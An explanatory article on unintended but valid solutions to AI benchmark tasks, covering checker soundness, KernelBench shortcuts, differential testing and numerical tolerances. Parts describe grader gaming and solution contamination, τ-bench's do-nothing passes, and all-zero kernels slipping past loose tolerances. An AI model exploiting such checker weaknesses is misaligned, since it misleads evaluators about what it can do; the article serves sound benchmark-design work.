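# Unintended but valid solutions to AI benchmark tasks, and how their equivalence is checked

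## What counts as a solution to a benchmark task

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure what a model can do. Each task requires a specific result, such as a repaired program, a number or a booked flight, and an automatic procedure checks whether the model has produced it. Task designers usually have one solution in mind, but models often find others. An unintended solution may be as good as the intended one, but the procedure can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. Distinguishing these cases requires a definition of a solution and a rule for when two solutions count as equivalent.

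### The parts of a task

Suppose a benchmark task is "Write a function that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n." That sentence is the specification, which is everything the task states about what a solution must do, including its rules and inputs. The designers also supply a reference solution, here a loop that adds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. The checker is the procedure that decides whether a submission passes. Here it could run the submitted function on n = 1, 10 and 100 and compare the results with the loop's. For other tasks it might be a proof checker, a script that inspects files, or a second model acting as judge. The designers also have an intention that isn't recorded in any file. They may have wanted to find out whether the model can write a loop, or they may have wanted only the sum.

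*SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that use tools over many steps), keeps the instruction, reference solution and checker in separate files, and excludes any task whose reference solution fails its own checker. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends the same practice, since a passing reference solution proves that the task is solvable and that the checker works. However, this tests the checker on only one solution, so a checker that fits the reference solution too closely will still pass it, even if it rejects other valid solutions.

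*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built 1,530 tasks from 80,870 public recordings of people typing commands at a terminal. A language model turned each usable recording into an instruction and a clean script, which became the reference solution. The instruction had to describe the final state, including file paths and formats, and could not name commands or steps. An agent then wrote tests and checked them in three ways: the full script had to pass every test, an untouched machine had to fail every test, and a cut-down script had to fail at least one. Even these careful checks did not include a correct solution that differed from the script.

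The checkers in *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, accepted all 96 sampled reference solutions (after some repairs) and all 85 alternative solutions, which used a different solver or design. They also rejected all the defective submissions, but these were easy to reject because they were either empty or reported results without the supporting files.

### Three sets of solutions

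The possible submissions to a task can be grouped into three sets, which can overlap. The intended set contains those the designers would accept if they understood them fully. The specification set contains those that do what the task states. The passing set contains those the checker passes. In an ideal task the three sets are identical. *BenchEvolver* (2026), a system that generates new benchmark tasks, comes close to requiring this. It counts a task as valid only when the statement, reference solution, tests and the software that runs them "define the same task". For programming contests, it compares the reference solution with a slow brute-force program and a set of expected outputs, both derived from the statement alone, and the pattern of disagreement among the three helps locate the fault.

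A solution is valid if it belongs to the specification set. When the checker fails a valid solution, that is a false rejection; when it passes an invalid one, that is a false acceptance. A valid unintended solution meets the specification by a route the designers did not foresee. People also speak of shortcuts, meaning solutions that do less work than the designers intended, or different work, and a shortcut can be valid or invalid. The summing task, with a checker that tries only n = 1, 10 and 100, has room for all of these:

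| Submission | Serves the intent | Meets the specification | Passes | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A loop from 1 to n | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intended solution |
| The formula n(n+1)/2 | Only if the designers did not care about loops | Yes, for suitable n | Yes | Valid unintended solution |
| Three stored answers, for n = 1, 10 and 100 | No | No | Yes | False acceptance |
| A correct loop that returns 55.0 where the checker compares text with "55" | Yes | Yes | No | False rejection |

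Software testers had names for these errors long before language models. They call a checker a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues write D for the oracle and G for an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that is always right. D is sound if G accepts everything D accepts (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), which rules out false acceptances. D is complete if it accepts everything G accepts (G(a) ⇒ D(a)), which rules out false rejections. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that fails every submission is sound and one that passes every submission is complete. Barr and colleagues add that an oracle cannot in general have both, and that nobody knows G outside trivial cases.

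For a benchmark, G can be defined by either the designer's intent or the specification. AI safety researchers have long studied the gap between the two. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* distinguishes the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system actually does. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. Such behaviour falls inside the specification set and outside the intended set. The US standards agency NIST uses the evaluator's intent to decide what counts as cheating, but validity has to rest on the specification, because a model has access to the specification and can only infer the intent.

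Some guessing remains, because task authors leave out what they expect any reader to infer. *TestJack* (2026), an audit method for coding benchmarks, therefore sorts the behaviour of a reference solution into three classes. An explicit requirement is one that an auditor can support with a clause from the task. An implicit requirement has no such clause, but a reader should infer it. Incidental behaviour is something the reference solution happens to do that other solutions need not copy. Deciding whether a reader should infer a given requirement is the hard part, and *TestJack* uses the models' own attempts at the task as evidence. This evidence is imperfect because models can share a misreading, which makes a clear requirement look ambiguous.

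*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) addresses the same problem with a thought experiment. It prompts a judge model to assess whether every fix would pass the tests if written by competent developers who have read the specification and know the code, but have never seen the tests or the original fix. A detail that the tests check is fair if the specification states it or leaves only one reasonable choice.

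Designers can still keep their tests hidden. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test instances from hidden requirements. If a task requires a program that handles all valid JSON files, a JSON file the model has never seen is a fair test. But if the task requires support for JSON and CSV and the checker also tests YAML, the checker adds a requirement that the task never stated. Anthropic describes a small example found in an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench. A task required a script without giving a file path, but the tests looked for the script at one particular path. An agent that saved a correct script elsewhere would have failed.

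### Functional equivalence and its domain

Equivalence has an exact definition when the solutions are programs. Two programs f and g are functionally equivalent on a domain D if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. The definition depends only on the outputs for each input, so f and g need not share any code.

The loop and the formula from the summing task show how much depends on D. The loop starts with a total of 0 and adds each i from 1 to n. The formula comes from writing the sum out twice, once forwards and once backwards. This gives n columns that each add up to n + 1, so the sum is n(n+1)/2. For n = 10 both programs return 55, and in ordinary arithmetic they agree on every non-negative integer.

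At n = −3, the loop has nothing to add and returns 0, whereas the formula gives (−3)(−2)/2 = 3. It is unclear whether this makes the formula a wrong answer, because the specification did not mention negative numbers and "the sum from 1 to −3" has no obvious meaning. Mathematicians conventionally give an empty sum the value 0, but one could equally treat the loop's 0 as incidental behaviour. Stating n ≥ 0 in the specification would avoid the problem.

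Computer arithmetic causes a second disagreement, this time on sensible inputs. A signed 32-bit integer, a common way of storing whole numbers, can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. For n = 65,535, the sum is 2,147,450,880, which just fits, and the loop returns it. The formula first computes 65,535 × 65,536 = 4,294,901,760, which does not fit. On a machine where numbers wrap around past the limit, the product becomes −65,536 and the function returns −32,768. This overflow first occurs at n = 46,341, so a checker that tries only 1, 10 and 100 would miss it. It does not occur in Python, whose integers grow as needed.

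The repaired formula returns 0 for n below 1 and halves whichever of n and n + 1 is even before multiplying. It matches the loop up to n = 65,535. At 65,536 the sum itself no longer fits in a signed 32-bit integer, and with wraparound both programs return −2,147,450,880. They are still equivalent there, but both are wrong, so matching a reference solution shows that a program is correct only where the reference is correct.

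Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, routinely make this kind of substitution. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) wrote a loop that sums the numbers below a given value v, which equals v(v−1)/2. The compiler GCC kept the loop but handled two numbers per pass. Clang, another compiler, replaced the loop with a check that v is positive, followed by the equivalent but strangely ordered calculation v + (v−1)(v−2)/2 − 1. Godbolt suspects that the order partly serves to avoid overflow, though he is not sure.

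The definition also assumes that both programs finish. Lopes and Monteiro, in *Automatic Equivalence Checking of UF+IA Programs*, use a weaker notion called partial equivalence, which requires that if two programs start in the same state and both terminate, they end in the same observable state. A program that never halts is therefore partially equivalent to every other program, so a benchmark would need a separate check that submissions finish. Someone also has to choose which variables count as observable output. Running time usually isn't included, so the loop, which takes n steps, and the formula, which takes a handful, count as equivalent unless the specification sets a time limit.

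### Kinds of sameness that checkers use

Few checkers test for functional equivalence directly, and many tasks do not ask for a program at all. In rough order from strict to loose, checkers look for:

1. Identical bytes: the submitted text or file matches the reference character for character.
2. Equal output on all inputs, which is functional equivalence. Tests can only sample it, unless the domain is small enough to try every input.
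3. Output within a tolerance, a numerical difference that the checker ignores.
4. The same final answer, whatever the working. The checker may compare whole strings, search for the answer inside a longer reply, or ask a judge model.
5. The same end state, such as the contents of a database or a folder after an agent has finished.
6. Compliance with a policy, where any conduct within the rules counts and there may be no single correct end state.

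Comparing text is a simple way to check answers, but it often treats a difference in format as an error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research results, partly because the checker rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the grading and tasks were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive agent setup. Because these changes were combined, it is unclear how much of the rise came from accepting rounded answers.

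A tolerance solves the rounding problem, but matching is then no longer an equivalence relation, because two submissions can both match the reference without matching each other. With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, 1.000 and 1.016 both match a reference of 1.008 but do not match each other.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say that checkers that match answers should accept different expressions with the same meaning. They also say that a checker that searches for the answer inside a reply should handle replies that put "not" in front of the answer or list every possible answer.

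End-state checks leave the most room for valid unintended solutions. For each task an agent solved in *TerminalWorld*, Chu and colleagues listed the distinct commands used by the agent or the reference script and calculated what share appeared in both. The median was 21.4%. One task was to find login details in a file of recorded network traffic. The reference script replayed the traffic through a tool called ettercap, while agents read the file directly with tshark, another tool, and some Python. The two solutions shared no commands, and the checker accepted both.

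An end state can also be too easy to reach. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts these tasks as solved if the database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline tasks. In their checklist, they recommend that designers list every state a successful attempt could produce and check the parts of the environment that should have stayed the same.

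Policy compliance is one of the looser standards because it allows many outcomes, but it can also be the stricter test. An agent can reach the right end state by breaking a rule on the way. It can also follow every rule and still fail, as happened when a model found a loophole in an airline's booking policy. Copying an answer from a leaked key or tampering with the scorer is not an equivalent solution under any of these standards, even if the output matches, because the model has not done what the task asks. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman class the first as solution contamination and the second as grader gaming.

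## How models find shorter solutions than the designers expected

Compilers replace a summing loop with a formula because programmers programmed them to. Language models find such replacements unprompted, and many of the best-documented cases come from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks drawn from the operations that neural networks perform. Each task is a working program in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, and the model must write a faster replacement with the same output. The replacement usually contains kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). One hundred tasks have a single operation, another hundred chain several operations, and fifty use whole networks.

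The PyTorch program is both the specification and the reference solution. The checker runs it and the replacement on five sets of random inputs, all of one fixed shape, and compares the outputs. It then times both programs and calculates the speedup as the PyTorch program's time divided by the replacement's. The designers had engineering techniques in mind, such as fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to slow memory and read back. But the prompt also permits "algorithmic changes" and includes the line "You are only limited by your imagination", so a mathematical shortcut doesn't break the rules.

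### Formulas that simplify

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1 by replacing each xᵢ with exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)). Suppose a task applies softmax to a list of n numbers and then takes the mean. Because the results add up to 1, their mean is 1/n, whatever the list was. For (1, 2, 3), softmax gives roughly 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the mean is 1/3. A kernel can therefore output 1/n without reading its input.

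This shortcut, which returns the constant 1/n instead of computing the mean of a softmax over n numbers, is equivalent to the original on every list of finite numbers, apart from rounding. If an entry is positive infinity, PyTorch's softmax returns "not a number", while the shortcut still returns 1/n. The mean must also cover the same numbers as the softmax, because if softmax works along each row of a table, the means of the columns are not constant.

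*KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of KernelBench, reports three tasks in which the reference program always outputs zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to all three that simply return zeros, with reported speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. More tests would not reject these solutions, because zero is the correct answer. In the task with the 34-fold speedup, the reference program multiplies two matrices, keeps only the largest number in each row, and subtracts the mean of that single number, which leaves zero. The last operation, GELU, maps zero to zero.

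The shortcut in the task with the 71-fold speedup is correct for the freshly initialised layer that the benchmark tests, but could fail in a trained network. The task's program normalises groups of numbers so that each group has a mean of zero, and then averages everything. PyTorch's group normalisation also has an adjustable scale and shift for each channel, which start at 1 and 0. Training can change them, and the average is then generally no longer zero. *KernelBench-Verified* describes the zero output as guaranteed for any weights, which is too strong for this task.

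Models also miss simplifications. In another KernelBench task, the program multiplies a batch of inputs by a weight matrix W, halves the results, adds up each row and rescales the total. Leaving out the final rescaling, the result for one input x is

Σₕ (Σᵢ xᵢWₕᵢ) / 2 = Σᵢ xᵢ (Σₕ Wₕᵢ) / 2.

The right-hand side sums the weights first, once for the whole batch, so each input then needs only one multiplication per entry. With 1,000 inputs of 1,000 numbers each and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a billion multiplications to a million, plus about a million additions to sum the weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's kernel used fusion to run 2.6 times faster than PyTorch, but it still performed every multiplication in the original.

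### Work that cannot affect the output

Some programs spend most of their time on steps that don't affect the result. The best-known example in KernelBench multiplies a diagonal matrix D, with a₁, …, a_N on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, by a full matrix B. The entry of the product in row i and column j is the sum of DᵢₖBₖⱼ over all k. Since Dᵢₖ is zero when k ≠ i, the sum is just aᵢBᵢⱼ, and the whole product can be computed by multiplying each row i of B by aᵢ.

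If both matrices are N × N, the full product takes N multiplications for each of N² entries, or N³, whereas scaling takes N². For N = 1,000, that is a million multiplications instead of a billion. The results agree for all finite numbers but can differ if B contains an infinity, because zero times infinity is "not a number" in computer arithmetic, and the full product would spread that value to other rows.

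Claude 3.5 Sonnet found this shortcut, and its kernel ran 13 times faster than PyTorch. Lange, Sun and colleagues later achieved a 51-fold speedup on a different GPU (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, 2025). Both speedups are far below the thousandfold saving in arithmetic because the fast kernel must still read all of B and write an equally large result.

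Ouyang and colleagues presented the shortcut as an interesting algorithmic optimisation, while Lange and colleagues used it as an example of a "cheating" kernel, on the grounds that the PyTorch baseline was inefficient. The shortcut is valid under the specification. Lange and colleagues' objection is to the task, because a large speedup over an inefficient baseline is weak evidence of a model's skill with GPUs.

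Another example is a kernel that ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. The original program performs a slow three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over its channels, and applies softmax across the channels. Averaging leaves only one channel, and the softmax of a single number is exp(x)/exp(x) = 1, so the model wrote 1.0 directly. Its code still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler probably deleted them, which would explain the speedup. This solution is also correct for all finite inputs.

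### Facts about the test inputs

A third kind of shorter solution gives the right output only because the tests leave out the inputs on which it fails. The function relu(z) returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a task that computes relu(x − 2) outputs zero for every x up to 2. A kernel that always returns zero passes if the tests use only those inputs. At x = 3 the correct output is 1, so the kernel is not equivalent to relu(x − 2).

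Whether the checker detects the error depends on how it draws x. Under a standard normal distribution, about 2.3% of values exceed 2, so any large test would expose the zero kernel. With a standard deviation of 0.4, only about one value in 3.5 million exceeds 2, and a test using five arrays of 100,000 numbers each would miss the error nearly nine times in ten. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, repeating the test will never reveal the error.

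The zero kernel is arguably valid in this last case. Every KernelBench task includes the code that generates its inputs, and Ouyang and colleagues write that this code specifies the inputs a kernel needs to handle. If the specification limits x to values between 0 and 1, returning zero is a valid solution. This argument fails for a normal distribution, where large values are unlikely but still allowed.

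A kernel can also pass without computing an average over many random numbers, because such averages vary little. If two lists each contain a million independent draws from a standard normal distribution, their mean squared difference, a common measure of error, is almost always within 0.01 of 2. A kernel that returns 2 without reading either list will pass nearly every time if the checker ignores differences below 0.01. Unlike the mean of a softmax, however, the correct result depends on the input, and should be 0 for two identical lists.

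A program's correctness can also depend on the shape of its inputs. The row-scaling kernel that Lange and colleagues published processes columns in blocks of 128. If the last block extends past the edge of the matrix, the code writes zeros there when it should write nothing. Those positions in memory belong to the following rows, so a matrix with 130 columns could come out wrong. Row scaling itself works for matrices of any size, so the error is in this implementation. KernelBench may not catch it because it tests only one size per task.

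Some benchmarks define a task only by examples. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) describes a task with two example inputs and outputs, for which the reference program takes five steps. The paper's system, SAD, found a four-step program. It multiplies each number in one list by half the matching number in the other, negates the result, and takes the larger of that result and the matching number in the second list. Both programs fit the examples, but so does one that copies the second list, cut to the length of the shorter list. Given the lists (−3) and (8), the four-step program returns 12 and the copying program returns 8. Since different functions can fit the same two examples, fitting them does not show that the four-step program is equivalent to the reference.

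### Removing the simplifiable tasks

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed KernelBench in early 2025 before using it. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* describes filters that remove a task if

- all its outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors could hide a wrong answer;
- its outputs barely change when the random inputs change, so that a kernel could store them; or
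- its outputs are nearly the same along a whole axis of the array, which makes the task unrealistically easy to speed up.

The review removed 45 of the 250 tasks, though the benchmark's own team later gave the number as 43. The removed tasks included formulas that reduce to a constant, such as mean(softmax(x)), and functions applied outside their useful range, such as relu(x − 2). They also included loss functions, averages over large arrays, and recurrent networks that kept information between calls. METR saved some tasks by varying the weights or the spread of the inputs, and warned that others were probably still flawed.

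These filters examine outputs, so they cannot distinguish a valid shortcut from an invalid one. The mean of a softmax and relu(x − 2) both look constant in the tests, but a constant is correct for all finite inputs to the softmax mean and only for some inputs to relu(x − 2). The filters also miss shortcuts whose outputs vary normally, such as those for multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

Lange and colleagues adopted similar filters and added one that could catch such cases, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified tasks whose PyTorch program was inefficient or did redundant work. Their lists of compromised tasks contain 88 of the 200 tasks in the first two levels, roughly 60 of them on this criterion alone. When they excluded these tasks, the average speedup of their own system fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

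That fall probably overstates how much of the speedup came from shortcuts. The list includes ordinary-looking tasks, such as a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a relu. It also includes two tasks that apply a function called Mish twice, which isn't redundant because a second Mish, unlike a second relu, changes the result. The judge model may have counted a program as inefficient because its operations were not fused, even though fusing them is the intended task.

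Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that the designers replaced a task only if they could not fix it, and kept unusual or redundant operations that occur in real programs. In tasks where a softmax followed a global mean and produced only ones, they changed the order of the operations. They also made the recurrent networks take their stored state as an input. This approach keeps more of the benchmark but deliberately leaves in some programs that can be simplified.

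### Search under pressure for speed or length

A model that rarely spots shortcuts can still find one by trying many programs and keeping the fastest one that passes. METR gave most models 300 attempts at each problem, with new attempts building on earlier ones, and performance was still rising at 200 to 300 attempts. If attempts were independent and one in a hundred found a shortcut, the chance that at least one of 300 would find it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The score uses only the best attempt, so that rare shortcut becomes the result. Search does not check equivalence, so it will select an invalid program as readily as a valid one if the checker passes both.

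Programmers have used this kind of search for decades. In *Superoptimizer* (1987), Massalin described a program that tried all short sequences of machine instructions, from the shortest upwards, and tested each on sample inputs. One of its discoveries computes the sign of a number x (−1, 0 or 1) in four instructions, without any explicit test of whether x is negative:

1. Double x. This moves its sign bit into the carry flag, a one-bit store that the processor uses in arithmetic.
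2. Subtract a second register and the carry from that same register, which leaves −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled number, including the carry. This sets the carry to 1 unless x was 0.
4. Double the second register and add the carry. The result is −2 + 1 = −1 for negative x, 0 for zero, and 0 + 1 = 1 for positive x.

The sequence works for every 32-bit integer, even though few people would think of writing it.

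Trying every sequence becomes impractical as programs grow. In *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2013), Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken introduced STOKE, a system that makes random edits to a program and scores each version on its speed and the number of wrong output bits in tests. It sometimes accepts a worse version, so the search can pass through incorrect programs to reach a better correct one. A formal verification step then checks the result. For a multiplication routine used in cryptography, STOKE found code 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the output of the GCC compiler at a high optimisation setting. In *Conditionally Correct Superoptimization* (2015), Sharma and colleagues searched for code that only has to match the original under stated conditions on its inputs, and sought to prove that it does.

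*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) presents Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, which builds a program one instruction at a time and learns from rewards for correctness and speed. It found programs that sort three numbers in 17 instructions and five numbers in 42, compared with 18 and 46 for the human benchmarks. Part of the saving came from a step that should find the smallest of three numbers, min(A, B, C), but computes only min(A, B). The result is the same because an earlier step ensures that B ≤ C.

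This step is equivalent to the original only when B ≤ C. For A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1, it returns 2 instead of the smallest number, 1. An earlier comparison in the routine ensures that B ≤ C before this step, so the routine as a whole sorts every input correctly. The maintainers of LLVM's C++ library adopted AlphaDev's sorting code. Cassio Neri soon published a three-number routine that was even shorter and faster.

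Short programs aren't always fast, and models often fail to find the faster one. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to turn planning problems into equations for a mathematical solver. Most of each model's programs with correct answers took longer to solve than an expert's version. Among comparable correct programs with fewer variables and constraints than the expert's, 57% were still slower. In one production-planning problem, GPT-5.5 used a separate variable for every way of running every production block. The expert reached the same optimum with one price for the shared labour and one bound per block. GPT-5.5's version needed about 236 times as much solver time.

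### Short recurrences in synthetic sequence tasks

Shortcuts can also appear in a network's internal computation, where they can't be read as code. Researchers often train small networks on artificial sequences because they know the rule that generates the data and assume that a successful network has learned it. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) used such a task to study how learning time grows with the number of parts a solution needs. At certain positions in a sequence, the next number was the sum of the previous K numbers, modulo 64. The intended solution had to find and add all K numbers, so the task should have taken longer to learn when K was larger.

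The networks learned K = 4 faster than K = 3, which led Dong to the explanation. If two neighbouring positions both follow the rule, then

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂ + … + sₜ₋ₖ

sₜ₋₁ = sₜ₋₂ + sₜ₋₃ + … + sₜ₋ₖ₋₁.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the terms they share and leaves sₜ = 2sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋ₖ₋₁. This formula uses only two earlier numbers, however large K is. For K = 3, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20 continues with 6 + 11 + 20 = 37, and the shortcut gives the same result, 2 × 20 − 3 = 37.

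The shortcut fails if the previous number did not follow the rule, because the second equation is then false. To find out which solution the networks had learned, Dong divided their accuracy at such positions by their accuracy where the shortcut works. At K = 2, where the shortcut saves nothing, the ratio was 0.94, so the networks were adding the numbers as intended. At K = 3 it was 0.11, and from K = 4 to K = 6 it was 0.03. Learning time rose from 300 training steps at K = 2 to 1,738 at K = 3, then fell to 962 at K = 6, where the original theory predicted around 300,000. Dong withdrew the measurements from K = 3 upwards as evidence of how much each additional part adds to learning time.

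The results come from small networks with eight training runs per setting, but a separate team found the same recurrence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained networks on sequences that followed one rule throughout. When the rule is to add the three previous numbers, the shortcut is sₜ = 2sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋₄. It cannot predict the fourth number, because that would require a number before the first, but it is equivalent to the intended rule from the fifth onwards. In Dong's task, the same formula is wrong at many positions.

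Some of the rules Chen and colleagues tested have shortcuts that reach much further back in the sequence and so start working later. The researchers found that this delay largely determined what the networks learned. When the shortcut became available after one or three predictions, the networks learned it easily and struggled with the original rule. With a delay of five or seven predictions, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. With a delay of nine or thirteen, they learned the original rule directly. The researchers could also suppress the shortcut by weighting errors on the first prediction 40 times as heavily, but the networks then learned the later positions more slowly.

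Dong recommends looking for the simplest alternative to the intended solution before treating success on a synthetic task as evidence that a network has learned the intended one. For sequences, that means searching for equations that link the targets at neighbouring positions, as the subtraction above does. If a shortcut exists, the test should include positions where it gives the wrong answer and score them separately. A safer choice is a task that provably has no such shortcut. In Dong's replacement task, the network must determine whether a selected set of random bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and the questions are spaced so that one answer gives no information about the next. A network that uses all but one of the selected bits can do no better than 50% accuracy, so it has to use every one of them.

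## Checking equivalence by running both programs

The most direct way to check whether two programs are equivalent is to run both on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Software engineers call this differential testing, and KernelBench and similar benchmarks rely on it. It suits unintended solutions well because the result doesn't depend on how a program produces its output. But it covers only the inputs tested, and for numerical programs someone also has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as equivalent.

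### The test step by step

A typical test of a numerical program goes as follows:

1. Draw an input at random from a chosen distribution.
2. Run the reference and the candidate on separate copies of that input, with identical weights and other stored values.
3. Check that the two outputs have the same shape and number format.
4. Compare each number c in the candidate's output with the matching number r in the reference's. The pair agrees if |c − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|.
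5. Reject the candidate if any pair disagrees. Otherwise repeat with a new input, and accept the candidate once it has passed the planned number of tests.

Here atol is the absolute tolerance, a fixed allowance, and rtol is the relative tolerance, an allowance set as a fraction of the correct value. If both are 0.01 and the correct value is 50, the candidate may be off by up to 0.51. If the correct value is 0.001, it may be off by about 0.01, ten times the value itself.

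Checkers need some tolerance because computers round after each operation, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in different orders can return different results. In the 32-bit floating-point format, numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, and 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. A program that computes (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ returns 0, while one that computes (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 returns 1. GPU kernels split long sums among many threads, so they often add numbers in a different order from the reference program.

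It is useful to compare what each program does to its input and stored values as well as the numbers it returns, as *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) did. One released kernel turned out to use a version of relu that overwrites its input, which changes the input only if it contains negative numbers.

### How many tests are enough

If two programs disagree on a fraction e of the possible test inputs, one random test misses the difference with probability 1 − e, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.1 and five tests, that is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A 95% chance of detection requires (1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e). For e = 0.01, that is 299 tests. Five tests reach 95% only if the programs disagree on at least 45% of inputs.

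KernelBench uses five tests, which is more reasonable than it looks. One input to a GPU kernel often contains millions of numbers, so a fault that affects one number in a thousand appears in practically every test. But the tests can't detect faults with e = 0, such as a missing relu. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that the benchmark draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, where relu changes nothing.

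Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Of 838 released kernels, tests on five random inputs rejected 177, and tests on 32 random inputs rejected 179. If the remaining faults had each affected one input in a hundred, 32 fresh random inputs would have caught more than a quarter of them. When the 32 tests instead used boundary cases, such as all zeros or extremely large numbers, they rejected 309 kernels.

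When both programs compute polynomials in exact arithmetic, the probability that random testing misses a difference can be bounded. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. Two different polynomials P and Q of degree at most d can therefore agree at no more than d points, since each of those points is a root of P − Q. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. If a tester draws each variable's value independently and uniformly from a finite set S, different polynomials P and Q agree with probability at most d/|S|, and n independent trials all miss the difference with probability at most (d/|S|)ⁿ.

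The polynomials (x + y)² and x² + y² differ by 2xy. If x and y are drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99, the two agree only when x or y is 0. This happens for 199 of the 10,000 pairs, or 1.99%, just under the lemma's bound of 2/100. Five independent trials would all miss the difference about three times in a billion.

The same reasoning gives a fast check of a matrix product. The check tests whether AB = C by choosing a random vector v of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bv) with Cv. The difference is a polynomial of degree 1 in the entries of v, so a wrong C passes each trial with probability at most 1/2 and passes twenty independent trials with probability below one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, a trial takes at most three million multiplications, while computing AB the ordinary way takes a billion.

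A few tests can sometimes prove a program correct if its form is known. The checker for the summing task tried n = 1, 10 and 100. If a submission were known to compute a polynomial of degree 2 or less, as n(n+1)/2 does, passing those three tests would prove it correct in exact arithmetic. The submission with three stored answers also passes them, because submissions are not required to compute such a polynomial.

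Ordinary programs can branch, so no comparable bound applies to them. For example, relu(x) and x are different functions that agree at infinitely many points. A program can also contain a special case for a single 32-bit input, which makes e about one in four billion and can't be detected from the program's length or running time. Floating-point arithmetic weakens the guarantee even for polynomials, because a checker with a tolerance may count two different values as equal.

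### Tolerances that hide faults and tolerances that reject correct programs

KernelBench has a task that applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The results in each row add up to 1, so they average about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, September 2026) reports that the largest correct value is 4.02 × 10⁻⁶, while the checker allows an absolute error of 10⁻⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in 16-bit arithmetic. A kernel that returns only zeros is therefore always within the allowed error, and it passes. This is a false acceptance, unlike the acceptance of GPT-5.5's zeros in the three tasks where zero was the right answer.

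Of the 60 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues examined, an output of all zeros also passes a second task at both tolerances and two more at the looser one. Two kernels in their own experiments benefited from these weak checks before they noticed. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. They regarded it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup, which made them suspicious because the hardware cannot move data that fast.

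The remedy is to measure the error relative to the size of the whole output. Agarwal and colleagues divide the square root of the summed squared errors by the square root of the summed squared correct values, and require a result below 2%. An output of zeros has a relative error of 100%. They also check known properties, such as whether each softmax row adds up to 1. That check is weak alone. A kernel that writes 1/393,216 in every position of a 393,216-element row would pass it, but with inputs between 0 and 1 its relative error would be about 28%.

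Tightening the tolerance causes the check to reject correct programs. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) found that PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of runs of correct kernels from Liger, a library of hand-written GPU code. Often the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case the exact value was about 0.00146491 and the kernel returned 0.00146484, but the 16-bit PyTorch reference returned 0.0018158, an error of 24%. Developers tend to respond by loosening the tolerance. Shi estimates that the developers of 11 kernel libraries loosened tolerances about 2.5 times for every time they tightened them, and one Liger test allows an absolute error of 10,000.

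No fixed tolerance can suit every input, because the rounding error of a sum grows with the size of its terms, even when the sum itself is close to zero. For one Liger kernel, correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs and 0.125 on degenerate rows, such as those nearly constant at zero. Using 0.125 for every input would allow errors on the normally distributed ones up to twenty times larger than the tolerance they need.

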